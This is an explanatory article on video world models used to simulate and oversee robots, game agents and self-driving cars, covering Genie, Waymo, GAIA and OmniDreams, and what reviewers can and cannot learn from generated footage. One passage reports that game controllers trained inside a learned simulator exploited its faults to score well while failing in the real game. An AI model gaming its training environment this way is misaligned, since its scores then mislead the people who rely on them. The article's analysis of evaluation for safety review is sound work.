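# Generative video world models as simulators that people can watch

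## What a video world model is and what its footage can show about an agent

A video world model is a machine-learning model that predicts what a camera will see next. It takes the frames the camera has already recorded and, usually, the actions an agent is about to take, and generates new video showing the predicted effects of those actions. Engineers who build self-driving cars, robots and game-playing agents use these models to test behaviour that no machine has yet carried out. Because the output is video, people can also watch it, which makes the models attractive to anyone who has to decide whether an agent is safe to run.

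Picture a robot arm at a table, with a cup of coffee in front of it and a camera overhead. The arm's *policy*, the part of the agent that turns observations into actions, takes in the latest image and an instruction ("put the cup on the tray") and outputs motor commands. With a video world model of this table one can ask a conditional question: if the camera has shown this much, and the arm now moves in such a way, what will the camera show next? There is no single answer. The model draws its frames from a probability distribution,

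p(future frames | past frames, actions),

where the bar means "given". The same push may slide one cup and tip another, depending on things the camera cannot see, such as how full the cup is. Two draws from the same starting image can therefore end differently.

Feeding the agent's actions to the generator is called *action conditioning*, and for many researchers it separates a world model from an ordinary video generator. *World Model for Robot Learning* (Hou, Li and colleagues, 2026) requires a world model to predict how the future changes with what the robot does, so believable video alone is not enough. *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) turns this requirement into a test, which takes two action sequences whose real effects differ and checks that the predicted futures differ in the same way. For example, the generator could start from the same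 first frame twice, with the arm pushing the cup left in one video and right in the other. If the cup moves to the tray both times, the generator has learned what usually happens to cups but little about how pushing affects them.

A *rollout* is one simulated future, built step by step from a starting observation. The model generates a frame or a short stretch of frames, adds them to its history and continues from there. If someone fixes all the commands beforehand, a robot arm will keep lifting even after a generated cup has slipped from its grip. In a *closed loop*, the policy receives each generated frame before it issues its next command, so it can react to the slip. This is closer to how a robot works, but an error in a frame now affects both the frames that follow and the policy's next command.

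### Hand-built simulators, and models that draw nothing

Roboticists had simulators long before they had video models. In a hand-built physics simulator, engineers supply the shapes, masses and friction coefficients of objects, equations of motion determine how the objects move, and a graphics program draws the result. *Deep Visual Foresight for Planning Robot Motion* (Finn and Levine, 2016) gives the example of a robot pushing a cup of coffee. A small error in the estimated amount of liquid or friction can make the robot push the cup too high above its centre of mass and spill it. These simulators also take a lot of work to build. According to *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Choromanski, Devin and colleagues, 2025), a report from Google DeepMind, someone has to make or find a realistic 3D model of every object, soft objects and people are very hard to simulate,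 and matching the simulator's pictures to real camera images can take months.

A video model learns all of this from footage, using the same training method for laptops, scissors and hands. But its parts aren't labelled, so an engineer can't look up the cup's mass and change it, as they could in a physics simulator. If the model represents the mass at all, it does so somewhere in its internal activations. Physics engines also still have an advantage when objects touch, and Choromanski and colleagues acknowledge that the engines' built-in structure helps with contact-rich tasks.

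At the other extreme, some models predict the future without rendering it. Most video generators do their main work on *latents*, compressed internal representations of frames, which a decoder turns back into pixels at the end. A model can leave out that last step. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (Wu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes two systems, V-JEPA 2-AC and DINO-WM, that predict how the features of an image will change under a candidate action and can compare the result with the features of a goal image. For the arm and the cup, the whole forecast would be a list of numbers and a distance to the goal. This takes less computation than rendering video, but is harder for a person to inspect. In Wang and colleagues' definition, decoding a predicted state into something visible is optional. So a world model can be good for control without producing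 anything a person can watch, and a developer who wants watchable futures has to generate them separately.

### A short history

The idea of a controller with a learned model of its surroundings goes back to papers Jürgen Schmidhuber wrote from 1990 on. *World Models* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018) popularized its modern form with an agent built from three networks. A vision network compressed each game frame into a short latent vector (32 numbers for a car-racing game). A memory network predicted a distribution over the next latent vector, given the action. The controller, a single linear layer with 867 parameters, mapped the current latent vector and the memory network's internal state to steering, acceleration and braking. The agent averaged 906 points over 100 trials of the racing game, which counts as solved at 900.

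Their second experiment, which is more relevant here, used a shooting game where the player must dodge fireballs. They trained the controller entirely inside the memory network's predictions, which they called a dream, and then moved it to the real game, where it survived for 1,092 time steps on average, well above the 750 required. The controller performed well even though the pictures decoded from the latents, which it never used, did not always contain the right number of monsters.

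Some controllers trained inside the predicted game learned to exploit its faults. They moved in ways that stopped the simulated monsters from firing or made fireballs vanish as they formed. When Ha and Schmidhuber nearly eliminated randomness from the predictions, the controller scored 2,086 out of a possible 2,100 in the simulated game but 193 in the real one, slightly below the 210 of a policy that acts at random. More randomness made the faults harder to exploit, and the controller that scored 1,092 in the real game had scored only 918 in its noisier simulation.

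In *Dream to Control*, Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues (2019) introduced Dreamer, an agent that learns its behaviour from thousands of parallel latent rollouts without generating the corresponding images. In the main version, an image decoder only supplied a training signal. In *DayDreamer*, Wu, Escontrela and colleagues (2022) ran the same algorithm on four physical robots. A four-legged one learned to roll over, stand up and walk in an hour. The researchers note that the decoder lets people inspect the model's predictions, but that the robot does not need it while learning from latent rollouts.

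Large video generators then made frames the intended output again. The survey by Wu, Luo and colleagues lists GAIA-1, which predicts driving video from text and actions; Genie, which learned playable worlds from unlabelled video; GameNGen, which simulates an existing video game in real time; and Genie 3, which generates worlds from a text prompt that a user can explore for several minutes.

### Three roles for the footage

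The same generator can do quite different jobs, which vary in where the actions come from and what happens to the frames after they are generated. What a viewer can conclude from a clip depends on both of these.

In the role of *outside simulator*, the model stands in for the world while somebody tests a finished policy. The policy and the generator take turns:

action now ~ policy(frames so far)
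next frame ~ p(next frame | frames so far, action now).

Choromanski and colleagues tested robot policies from the Gemini Robotics family in a version of the video generator Veo 2 that they had adapted to robot data. People watched the eight-second rollouts and marked each as a success or a failure. The simulated scores ranked eight versions of the policy in nearly the right order, although the predicted success rates were lower than the real ones.

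Such footage shows what the agent would do, which can be more useful than the score. When told to put a pink brush in a bowl, one policy reached for a banana. The gripper worked, but the policy steered it towards a familiar object instead of the one in the instruction. When told "Quick, grab the red block!", the policy touched a person's hand with the gripper. The researchers then rebuilt the unsafe scenes with real props, and the real robot behaved in the same unsafe way.

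*DreamTest* (2026) distinguishes testing an agent in a world model from the older practice of training a policy in one, because a tester has to start an episode from a chosen configuration and find out whether the agent would fail from there. A model that is good enough for training may not be good enough for this kind of test.

When footage serves as *planner's options*, the agent uses it to choose its own actions. The survey *Robotic Video World Models* (2026) describes a method that proposes several action sequences, generates a video for each, and scores the videos against an objective. Finn and Levine built an early version for pushing objects. They trained a video predictor on 50,000 pushes by ten robot arms. A user marked a pixel on an object and where it should end up. The planner then sampled action sequences at random, used the predictor to estimate how likely each was to bring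 the pixel to its goal, and drew new samples around the best ones. It carried out the first action of the winning sequence, then took a new image and planned again.

Here a viewer could learn which options the agent was choosing between. Suppose the arm drags the cup along the edge of the table. If the rejected clips include a path through the middle, the planner had a safer option but scored it lower, whereas if every clip runs along the edge, the fault is that it never proposed a safer path. A viewer who saw only the clip of the chosen path couldn't tell which had happened.

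A *policy's own forecast* is footage that the policy generates together with its action. Researchers call such a policy a world action model. It draws both from a joint distribution,

p(future frames, actions | current observation, instruction).

Hou and colleagues use this distribution to relate the different kinds of model. Averaging over all the future frames gives an ordinary policy, and fixing the actions gives a simulator. A forecast of this kind might show a viewer what the agent expects, such as the cup upright on the tray or on the floor. But several of these policies benefit from video prediction during training and can leave it out when the robot runs. Fast-WAM, one of the systems in their survey, skips the video at run time, so it produces no forecast for a viewer to watch.

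A wrong frame means something different in each role. Suppose a generated cup passes through a table. In an outside simulator, the error comes from the simulator, not the policy being tested. If a planner scores this future, the error may lead it to choose a bad action, so the frame could help explain an accident. In a policy's own forecast, the frame may reveal a mistaken prediction that the action depends on, or only a rendering error in a branch of the network that doesn't affect the action.

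### Four questions about any clip

Suppose a safety reviewer watches twenty generated clips of a robot arm carrying a cup to a tray, and nothing spills. How much this should reassure her depends on whether the predicted future is right, whether the clips include the dangerous future, whether the camera view shows the true state of the table, and whether the footage reflects what actually determines the arm's movements.

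Smooth video is weak evidence that a prediction is right. Wu, Luo and colleagues distinguish temporal coherence, where neighbouring frames fit together, from world consistency, where some possible course of events could have produced the whole clip. A clip in which a cup leaves the picture and comes back as a different cup can be temporally coherent without being world-consistent. Choromanski and colleagues show a milder case in which a new object appears from nowhere while the gripper is handling another one. Anyone can spot that error on a second viewing, but they wouldn't see that a friction coefficient was slightly too high, even though whether a drink spills may depend on it.

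Even with a perfect model, a small sample of clips can miss rare events. If the arm spills the coffee once in a thousand attempts, twenty independent clips have about a 2 percent chance of containing a spill. A reviewer can ask the generator for a spill, but the clip will show what the accident would look like without showing how likely it is. In an example from Wu, Luo and colleagues, a pedestrian might wait or might step in front of a car, and a generator can draw the rare crossing without assigning it a reliable probability.

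The camera also limits what the footage can show. Wu, Luo and colleagues treat video as a partial and lossy record of a hidden world, in which different states can produce the same images. An opaque cup looks the same from the side whether it is full or empty, and a better generator can't show what the camera could not have recorded. The arm might also interfere with the camera, for instance by blocking it, and then a model could predict the footage accurately without predicting what happens on the table.

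That leaves the *decision basis*, the information and computation that produce the agent's action. The history above gives reasons not to assume that footage shows it. Ha and Schmidhuber's controller acted on latents and a memory state, while the decoder drew images for people. Even Finn and Levine's planner, which depended on a video predictor, scored its options by the predicted motion of pixels, not by the predicted images. In an outside simulator, the footage is more closely tied to the decision because the policy receives the generated frames, but the clip still shows the movement and not the reason for it. The arm may carry the cup around a laptop because the laptop is there, or because most of its training demonstrations curved that way. The two cases would look identical until somebody moved the laptop.

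## How an interactive video generator turns actions into frames

An engineer can move a laptop in a simulated future by editing the first image and letting the generator continue from there. How far to trust the new clip depends on how the generator produces each frame from the earlier ones. Most current systems use roughly the same method. They compress the recent frames, start the next stretch of video as random noise, and remove the noise in steps, guided by the earlier frames and the agent's action. Then they turn the result back into pixels and add it to the history.

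### From noise to a frame

A colour frame of 1280 by 720 pixels contains about 2.8 million numbers, too many for a large network to process 24 times a second. An autoencoder therefore compresses the video into a smaller set of numbers called latents. Developers train its encoder and decoder together until the restored video closely resembles the input. Open models such as Wan and HunyuanVideo typically compress video 8 times in height, 8 times in width and 4 times in time, so four frames become one grid of 160 by 90 cells. Each cell commonly holds 16 numbers, which reduces the four frames from 11 million values to about 230,000. The decoder has to estimate some of the lost detail, and a thin wire on the table can disappear at this stage, before the model has predicted anything.

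The generator learns to produce such grids from noise. In flow matching, the training program takes a clean latent from real footage, z_data, draws a grid of random noise of the same size, ε, and mixes them:

z_k = (1 − k) ε + k z_data.

Here k runs from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (the clean latent). It measures progress in removing noise and has nothing to do with time in the video, for which Wu and colleagues use a separate symbol, t. As k increases, the mixture travels in a straight line from the noise to the data, with velocity z_data − ε. The diffusion transformer, written v_θ, receives the mixture, the value of k and the conditions c (earlier frames, actions and text). It learns to predict the velocity by minimizing

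E ‖ v_θ(z_k, k, c) − (z_data − ε) ‖²,

where E stands for the average over training clips, noise draws and values of k.

When the model generates a new future there is no clean latent to aim at. It starts from fresh noise at k = 0 and follows its own predicted velocity in steps of size Δ:

z_{k+Δ} = z_k + Δ · v_θ(z_k, k, c).

Mathematicians call this an Euler update, the simplest way to solve a differential equation numerically.

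One big step isn't enough, even though the training paths are straight, because the network's input doesn't determine which clean latent the path leads to. The prediction with the smallest squared error is therefore the average over all the futures that are still possible. Suppose a future is a single number, +1 if the cup stays upright and −1 if it tips, with equal odds, and the noise draw is 0.4. The noise carries no information about the outcome, so the average clean value is 0 and the best velocity is −0.4. A single full step would land on 0, a cup halfway between standing and lying, which in a real image would be a blur. Four quarter steps, with the best prediction at each, lead to 0.30, 0.24, 0.35 and finally 1.00, so the cup stays upright. From a draw of −0.4, the same procedure ends at −1, and the cup tips.

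The randomly drawn noise determines which of the possible futures appears. Each denoising step takes time because it requires a full pass through the network, so developers of real-time generators often add a further round of training that reduces the number of steps needed to a handful.

### How actions, text and earlier frames enter

The transformer first cuts the latent grid into patches of 2 by 2 cells and turns each patch into a *token*, a vector that it can process as a unit. Each token then takes in information from the others through an operation called attention, which gives the most weight to the most relevant tokens. Earlier frames enter as extra tokens without noise, so a patch that will show the cup's handle can draw on the handle in the previous frame. A language model turns the text prompt into vectors, and the video tokens attend to those as well. An action is usually a few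 numbers that describe, for example, joint movements, a steering angle or a key press. A small network converts these numbers into a vector, and the transformer adds this vector to the tokens of the matching frames or uses it to rescale its internal signals.

Most internet video has no record of anyone's actions. The first Genie model therefore learned a small set of action codes from neighbouring frames, with each code standing for a common kind of change. Its successor, Genie 2, also learned from a large video dataset, and Google DeepMind (2024) said it could simulate the consequences of actions such as jumping and swimming.

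A generator that only has to produce a finished clip can remove the noise from all the frames at once. Each frame then draws on later frames as well as earlier ones, and if the cup is on the tray at the end, the middle of the clip can adjust to that. An interactive generator cannot work this way, because the agent has not chosen its later actions yet. It has to split the prediction into a chain,

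p(x_1, …, x_T | a_1, …, a_T) = ∏_t p(x_t | x_1, …, x_{t−1}, a_1, …, a_t),

where x_t is the frame, or small group of frames, at step t and a_t is the action that leads to it. If the autoencoder packs four frames into a group, a command that arrives just after a group has started must wait for the next one. At 24 frames a second this adds up to a sixth of a second to the delay, on top of the computing time.

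### Why small errors accumulate

Parker-Holder and Fruchter (2025) write in *Genie 3*, Google DeepMind's announcement of the model, that generating an environment step by step is harder than generating a whole video, because inaccuracies tend to build up. During ordinary training, the model predicts each frame from earlier frames of real footage. At run time, it predicts from frames it generated itself, so if it has drawn a cup slightly too far left, the next prediction starts from the misplaced cup.

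A simple model shows how much depends on the way errors carry over. Let e_n be the error after n steps, δ the new error that each step adds, and L the factor by which an existing error grows or shrinks:

e_{n+1} = L e_n + δ.

Suppose each step multiplies the existing error by L and adds a new error δ. At six groups of frames a second, a minute takes 360 steps. If L is 0.98, the error levels off at about 50δ, and if L is exactly 1, it reaches 360δ. If L is 1.02, it reaches about 62,000δ, and the picture becomes unrecognizable long before then. A real scene has many kinds of error, each with its own L, so errors in a table's wood grain may shrink while errors in a cup's position keep growing.

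To reduce L, some developers add noise to the earlier frames during training, which teaches the network not to rely on them completely, and some train the model on its own rollouts so that it learns to recover from errors. Both methods work best on errors that look wrong. A table edge that has started to melt is unlike anything in the training footage, and the network can push it back towards a normal edge. But a cup that has slid a centimetre too far looks normal, so the network doesn't correct it. A reviewer therefore can't judge the accumulated error by how good the last frames look.

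### A minute of video in tokens

Giving the model a long history would help, but the number of tokens it must process rises quickly. At the compression above, each group of four frames becomes a grid of 160 by 90 cells, which is divided into patches of 2 by 2 cells to give 80 × 45 = 3,600 tokens. At 24 frames a second, six groups a second make 21,600 tokens a second, or about 1.3 million a minute.

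If the generator uses the whole minute to draw the next group of frames, attention compares each of the 3,600 new tokens with 1.3 million old ones, which is about 4.7 billion comparisons. The model repeats this in every layer at every noise-removal step, and it must draw six groups a second to keep up with a user. It can save its intermediate results for old tokens to avoid recomputing them, but these take up memory. In a transformer with 40 layers and vectors of 5,120 numbers, stored at 16 bits each, they take about 0.8 megabytes per token, or roughly a terabyte for the minute, which is more than a single AI chip holds in memory.

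These numbers are illustrative and do not describe Genie 3, whose design is not fully public. A developer can save memory by dropping the oldest frames, keeping them in a coarser form, or storing them elsewhere and retrieving only those that show what is about to come into view. Each method can lose information. For example, a household robot might leave a pan on a lit stove, work in another room for two minutes and come back. If the generator's history covers only the last minute, it has no record of the flame. The generator will draw the stove as it would usually look in such a kitchen, so the reviewer would see a safe kitchen.

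An explicit 3D model of the room would keep the pan in place. Parker-Holder and Fruchter note that NeRFs and Gaussian splatting depend on such a model to let a viewer move through a consistent scene. Genie 3 has no explicit 3D model, and they argue that its worlds are more dynamic as a result, because it creates them frame by frame from a description and the user's actions.

### Genie 3 and the SIMA tests

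Genie 3, which Google DeepMind announced in August 2025, responds to a user in real time at 720p and 24 frames a second. Parker-Holder and Fruchter report that its environments remain largely consistent for several minutes and that its visual memory reaches back as far as one minute. In one example, the trees beside a Greek temple stay the same as they go in and out of view over 40 seconds. A scene can stay consistent for several minutes if the camera keeps returning to the same objects, but an object that has been out of sight for longer than the memory lasts may look different when it reappears.

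Users can also change the world while it runs, by typing what should happen. Google DeepMind calls these changes promptable world events. Engadget's *Google DeepMind's Genie 3 can dynamically alter the state* describes a demonstration in which a prompt added a herd of deer to a ski run. The deer did not move very realistically.

To test whether agents could use these worlds, the researchers connected Genie 3 to SIMA, Google DeepMind's general-purpose agent for 3D virtual environments. They generated several worlds and gave SIMA a set of goals in each. SIMA pursued the goals by sending navigation commands, and Genie 3 generated what followed. The researchers say Genie 3 was not given the goals. This matters for any test, because a generator that had them could show the agent succeeding. The announcement presents the experiment as a check that such worlds are suitable for training agents, and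 gives no success rates. The experiment is evidence that the closed loop between agent and generator runs, but not that SIMA's results there would match its results elsewhere.

Parker-Holder and Fruchter also list what Genie 3 could not do. An agent could perform only a narrow range of actions itself, although typed events could change the world without the agent acting. Simulating interactions between several independent agents was still a research problem. The model could not reproduce real places with perfect accuracy, legible text often appeared only if the prompt had supplied it, and sessions lasted minutes rather than hours. At launch it accepted only text, as TechTalks' *The promise and limitations of DeepMind’s Genie 3* (2025) noted, so users could not start it from a photograph of a particular room. Even so, Waymo has since built a driving simulator on it.

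### Genie 4

In January 2026, paying subscribers in the United States got access to a prototype for exploring generated worlds (Rivas, Breece and Chambers, 2026, *Project Genie*). Google DeepMind announced the successor, Genie 4, in late October. Subscribers got access to it on November 18 (Rivas and Kumar, 2026, *Genie 4 is now available*), and developers got access a day later (Google, 2026, *Genie 4 is now available on the Gemini API*).

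Genie 4 still produces 720p video at 24 frames a second, now with sound, and a user can start it from an image as well as from text. According to 凤凰网's *谷歌向开发者开放世界模型Genie 4* (2026), a Chinese news report that draws on Google's documentation, the model generates frames over a rolling window without building a lasting 3D scene, sessions stop after 120 seconds, and objects are most stable in the first 45 to 90 seconds. Gangwar (2026), in *Google's Genie 4 lets you build worlds that sound and move*, describes two minutes as double Genie 3's limit, but that was the limit of the public version at the time. Google raised Genie 3 sessions to three minutes in November, so they can currently run longer than Genie 4 sessions.

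With a good connection, the picture responds to a key press in 0.2 to 0.5 seconds, according to 凤凰网. That is fast enough for a person exploring a landscape, but a car at 50 kilometres an hour covers three to seven metres in that time. The delay would make a driving policy in such a loop brake late, unless the simulation paused until it received the policy's next action.

In a larger change, language models now help direct the events. As Gangwar explains, Gemini 3.8 Flash breaks a requested event into smaller steps, monitors the scene as Genie 4 generates it, and revises the steps if the user intervenes. 虎嗅网's *谷歌世界模型Genie 4似乎很强，但只能撑2分钟？* (2026) gives the example of a kitchen fire, where smoke should come next, then the sprinklers, then people reacting. The developers call this combination of a language model and a diffusion generator a hybrid world model. It should make long chains of events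 more coherent, but the order of events then reflects what is plausible according to the language model, as well as what the video generator has learned about fires. For example, the sprinklers will tend to work in the video if they always work in the language model's plan.

Google DeepMind's *Genie 4* includes a robotics experiment with the same arrangement. Another language model, Gemini 4 Argon, writes a detailed plan for a task, and Genie 4 receives the steps as text captions while it renders the robot. In the SIMA tests the generator received the agent's commands but not its goals, whereas here the captions describe what is supposed to happen. A caption such as "the gripper lifts the tube" can lead Genie 4 to render a successful lift, whether or not real motor commands would achieve one. Such footage can help a person check whether a plan makes sense, but it doesn't test the policy that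 would have to carry it out.

Google DeepMind lists four of Genie 3's five stated limitations again for Genie 4, which still has trouble with several agents, real places and legible text, and is still limited to short sessions. heise online's *Like 2021 with LLMs* reports an extension that uses real locations from Street View, though Google DeepMind still does not promise perfect accuracy. Google DeepMind also warns that details and object permanence can drift, especially in long simulations, after several complex edits, or as the user moves around the scene. Someone looking for an agent's weaknesses would also want to run long simulations with many edits.

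### What an overseer can do with the interface

Rerunning a generated video with a change is more useful than rewatching a saved clip, but it requires the starting frames, the timed list of actions, the text prompts, the noise draws and the exact version of the model. With all of these, an overseer can stop the robot arm at second twelve, change one command and compare the two results. Small rounding differences between chips may still prevent an exact repeat, particularly where errors grow from step to step. A commercial service may not allow reruns at all. 凤凰网 reports that a Genie 4 session cannot be reopened once it has ended, so the overseer would keep the recording but could not go back to an earlier point and try a different action.

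She can also change the starting image. To test whether the arm curves around the laptop because the laptop is there, she would take a photograph of the table, edit the laptop out, and run the same policy from both images. Using the same noise in both runs removes some of the chance variation, but not all of it, because the same noise may lead to a different future once the image has changed. The generator also has to fill in whatever the photograph leaves out, such as the weight of the cup or the space behind the camera, and it may do so differently each time. She should therefore look for a difference that persists over many pairs of clips.

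Typed events let her introduce trouble that the starting image does not contain. The abstract of *Genie 3*, a NeurIPS talk on the model, presents them as a way to model counterfactuals, meaning what would have happened if one thing had been different. The prompt "A person reaches for the cup" tests how the arm copes, because it introduces a cause and leaves the outcome to the policy and the generator. "The cup spills" does not test this, because the generator has to supply a cause for the spill, which might be a bump that the arm's actual commands would never have produced. Even with the first prompt, the generator may change other things besides adding the person, since it has learned which events tend to occur together in video, not how to keep everything else the same.

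Finally, she can generate many futures from the same start by changing only the noise. This is cheaper than breaking real cups, but Genie 4 still costs about $6.05 a minute, or about a dollar for a ten-second clip. To have a 95 percent chance of seeing the once-in-a-thousand spill, she would need about 3,000 independent clips, which would cost about $3,000. The highest access level that 凤凰网 lists allows 1,000 requests a day, so generating them would take at least three days, and a person or program would then have to watch more than eight hours of video. The estimate of 3,000 clips assumes that spills are as frequent in the generator as on the real table, which she can check only by comparing the clips with real attempts.

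## Driving simulators that generate camera and lidar data

Companies that build self-driving cars have plenty of real footage to compare a simulator with, because their test cars record as they drive. The simplest simulator is a replay, in which an engineer feeds a recorded drive to new driving software and checks what the software would have done. This works until the software does something the recorded car did not.

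### Where a recording runs out

Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) compares testing new software on a recorded drive to stepping into a video replay, where the traffic is "completely indifferent to your actions". Suppose the recorded car drove at a steady 50 kilometres an hour, with another car ten metres behind it at the same speed. In the replay, the new software detects a child near the kerb and brakes, slowing the car by 4 metres per second every second. The car behind keeps its recorded speed and hits the tested car after about 2.2 seconds, although a real driver would probably have braked as well.

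Recorded camera images also become wrong when the simulated car leaves the recorded path. Suppose the software steers two metres to the left of that path to pass a parked van. If the front camera covers 120 degrees with an image 1,280 pixels wide, a van ten metres ahead shifts by about 74 pixels, but a building fifty metres ahead shifts by only 15. A strip of the building about 59 pixels wide should then appear from behind the van, but the recorded frame doesn't show it.

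Other frames from the same drive may show the missing strip, and reconstruction methods such as Gaussian splatting combine the frames into a 3D scene. These methods work well near the recorded path. Further away, the images can have blur, ghosting, missing areas and floating pieces of geometry, according to *NVIDIA OmniDreams* (2026), a technical report on a generative driving simulator.

A generative model fills gaps in a recorded drive with what it has learned from other streets. NVIDIA gives the example of a car that turns right at a junction where the recorded car went straight on. The recording may contain only a glimpse of the side street, so the model generates a plausible one. An engineer can then test how the driving software handles such streets, but the real side street might have a hidden driveway that the generated one lacks.

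A simulator can generate better images without making its traffic react to the car. In *Beyond the Benchmark* (2026), a world model generates the front camera's view, but the other road users follow their recorded paths. To check that the simulation does not cause failures, the researchers replayed the human driver's recorded path in it, and that path completed all 90 test events. A car that behaves differently from the human driver can still meet traffic that does not respond to it. The researchers start each run only 1.2 seconds before the event, which leaves little time for the car to diverge from the recorded drive.

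### The Waymo World Model

Waymo, which runs robotaxis in several American cities, announced its own generative simulator in February 2026. The Waymo World Model is built on Genie 3, so it draws on what that model learned from a very large and varied set of videos. Waymo says companies in the industry usually train simulators only on their own road data, which limits the simulators to situations their cars have encountered.

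Waymo then adapted the model to driving and to its own sensors. Besides cameras, its cars carry lidar, which measures distances by timing the reflections of laser pulses and produces a cloud of points in 3D space. Internet videos contain no lidar data, so Waymo trained the model further to apply what it had learned from 2D video to the point clouds that Waymo's lidar would produce. The finished model generates both camera images and lidar data.

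Engineers can control the simulator in three ways. They can change how the car drives, for example to test whether it could safely have gone ahead when it yielded. They can change the layout of a scene, including the roads, the traffic signals and what other road users do. They can also describe the time of day, the weather or an entire scene in words. In the yielding example, the answer depends on what the other driver would have done, which no recording contains, so the simulator may have to generate it.

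The model can also turn an ordinary dashcam or phone video into a simulation of what Waymo's sensors would have recorded on the same drive. Waymo's examples come from Norway, Death Valley and Arches National Park in Utah. Waymo says this method gives the highest degree of realism and factuality because the simulation derives from real footage. That claim is reasonable for whatever the camera filmed, but the model still has to infer the lidar points and generate the rear view, which the camera didn't film.

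Waymo built a more efficient variant for long scenes, such as two cars negotiating a narrow lane. In the clips Waymo shows, the car passes a vehicle stopped in a freeway lane and climbs a steep street among motorcyclists. Waymo describes the efficiency gain as dramatic but gives no figure.

The best-known clips show rare scenes that engineers requested in words: a tornado, an elephant, a lion, a pedestrian dressed as a T-rex, and a flooded cul-de-sac with furniture floating in it. They demonstrate that the model can generate such scenes as both camera and lidar data, and an engineer could use them to learn whether the driving software stops for a large animal it has never encountered. The clips don't establish that a real elephant would move the same way or return the same lidar points, and Waymo's announcement contains no measurements of either. It also doesn't compare simulated and real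 driving results.

Waymo's cars have since had trouble with more ordinary hazards. In May 2026 the company recalled about 3,800 vehicles because some could not avoid standing water, according to DoNews' *世界模型在自动驾驶应用，为什么卡在施工道路？* (2026), a Chinese commentary. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that in November it recalled all 4,488 of its driverless cars after some entered closed freeway lanes or failed to stay stopped for police hand signals. The failures show that the ability to generate a flood in simulation doesn't guarantee that the driving software will handle one. The recalls alone don't show whether the world model was at fault, and DoNews warns against blaming it. The simulator may have drawn a flooded road badly, or Waymo may not have run the right test.

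### Wayve's GAIA models

Wayve, a British company that develops driving software, has published more about how its simulators work. *GAIA-2* (Russell, Hu and colleagues, 2025) extended Wayve's earlier model, GAIA-1, to as many as five cameras at once. Wayve trained a transformer with 8.4 billion parameters on about 25 million two-second clips from Britain, the United States and Germany. To handle five views together, it compressed the video by a factor of 32 in height and width and 8 in time, so eight frames from one camera become a grid of 420 cells.

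GAIA-2 takes the tested car's action as two numbers, speed and curvature (how sharply the path bends). It can also take a 3D box for each nearby vehicle, cyclist or pedestrian, and details of the scene such as the weather, the number of lanes and the state of the traffic lights. An engineer can use these inputs to make another car brake suddenly or to steer the tested car into oncoming traffic.

The researchers tried the second of these, specifying a sharp right turn but leaving the speed open. In the generated video, the car slowed as it veered across the road, and an oncoming vehicle swerved out of its way. The model supplied both the slowing and the swerve, and the clip doesn't show how likely either would be on a real road.

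One GAIA-2 example points to a problem for safety tests. Given only the speed profile of a car starting from rest, the model generated a British traffic light changing from red and amber to green. That is a sensible guess, since cars usually pull away when the light changes. But if driving software wrongly pulled away at a red light in a simulator with the same tendency, the simulator might turn the light green, and the clip would show a legal start. An engineer can guard against this by fixing the state of the light as an input, but would have to do the same for anything else the simulator could change to make a mistake look correct.

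Russell and colleagues measured how closely GAIA-2's images and motion resemble real footage, and whether other road users appear inside their bounding boxes. They did not test whether software that drives badly in GAIA-2 also drives badly on the road. Visual quality is a poor substitute for such a test. *Validate the Dream Before You Trust Its Verdict* (2026) compared two driving world models and found that the better-looking one followed the car's actions less accurately.

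Wayve released GAIA-3, which is meant for evaluation, in December 2025. It has 15 billion parameters and ten times as much training data, and it can re-create a test for a vehicle with a different arrangement of cameras. *Wayve’s GAIA-3 generative world model now available for autonomous driving validation* (James, 2025) reports the company's statements that simulated results closely mirror real driving and that the share of synthetic tests it has to reject fell fivefold, but gives no data for either. Wayve is also working with the University of Warwick on DriveSafeSim, a project funded by the British government to validate such models for safety evaluation.

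### OmniDreams and AlpaSim

NVIDIA splits the work between several programs. AlpaSim, its open-source driving simulator, tracks where everything is, and OmniDreams only draws what the cameras would see. In the loop described in Radiance Fields' *NVIDIA Unveils AlpaSim at CES*, the driving policy receives camera images and returns a planned path. A controller and a simplified vehicle model work out how the car would follow that path, and a physics module keeps it on the ground. Meanwhile, a traffic simulator moves the other vehicles and the pedestrians. AlpaSim combines the results into an updated state.

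The system then draws a sketch of that state for each camera, with lines for lanes and crossings and shaded boxes for road users. OmniDreams turns the sketches into realistic video. It follows a text prompt for weather and lighting, and uses its own recent frames to keep the video continuous.

This arrangement helps with video generators' limited memory. The four-camera version of OmniDreams uses only the last 32 frames, or about a second of video, plus the first frame of the run. If a van disappears behind a building for five seconds, the generator no longer has any frames of it, but AlpaSim still has its position. The van will reappear in the right place, though its colour may be different.

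Image quality still declines during a run. In the best version, the Fréchet video distance rose from 95.5 in the first five seconds of a twenty-second run to 268.4 in the last five. This metric compares the statistics of generated and real clips, and a lower score means they are more alike. Errors in the images don't directly change the simulated cars' positions, but they can cause the policy to interpret the scene incorrectly.

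Generating frames in groups also causes a longer delay in the four-camera version. It makes 16 frames at a time, so AlpaSim has to fix everyone's path for the next 533 milliseconds before requesting the frames. Faster chips don't remove this delay, because it is simulated time. The researchers hope to shorten the groups in later versions and eventually generate one frame at a time.

*NVIDIA OmniDreams* tests whether its generator evaluates driving policies correctly by running four policies through 501 scenes, once with OmniDreams and once with NuRec, NVIDIA's reconstruction-based renderer. The policies ranked in the same order with both, based on their rate of collisions and off-road incidents. The paper treats this as direct evidence that the generator is a faithful proxy for the real world.

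The evidence is weaker than that. Two unrelated rankings of four policies would agree by chance one time in 24, and three of these four were the same policy with four, two or one cameras, which are easy to rank. The reference was another simulator, not real driving. The test also counted incidents only while the car was within four metres of its recorded path, where reconstruction works well and a generator is least needed. Farther from the path, the researchers show that OmniDreams's video stays much closer to real footage than NuRec's does, but not that its evaluations of driving policies are correct. An issue brief from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) concludes that no existing benchmark is adequate for evaluating a world model for safety-critical use.

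### Watching a run beside its record

The hybrid's main advantage for diagnosing failures is that engineers can see the simulated state next to the generated video. AlpaSim shows the generated camera view beside a view from above, with the tested car in green and its planned path as a yellow line. Suppose the car hits a cyclist. If the state contains a cyclist but the camera view shows an empty lane, the generator is at fault, and an engineer can learn little about the policy from the run. If the cyclist is clearly visible and the yellow line goes through him, the engineer should examine the policy. If the line goes around him and the car hits him anyway, the problem is probably in the controller or the vehicle model. With video alone, the engineer would have trouble telling the last two cases apart.

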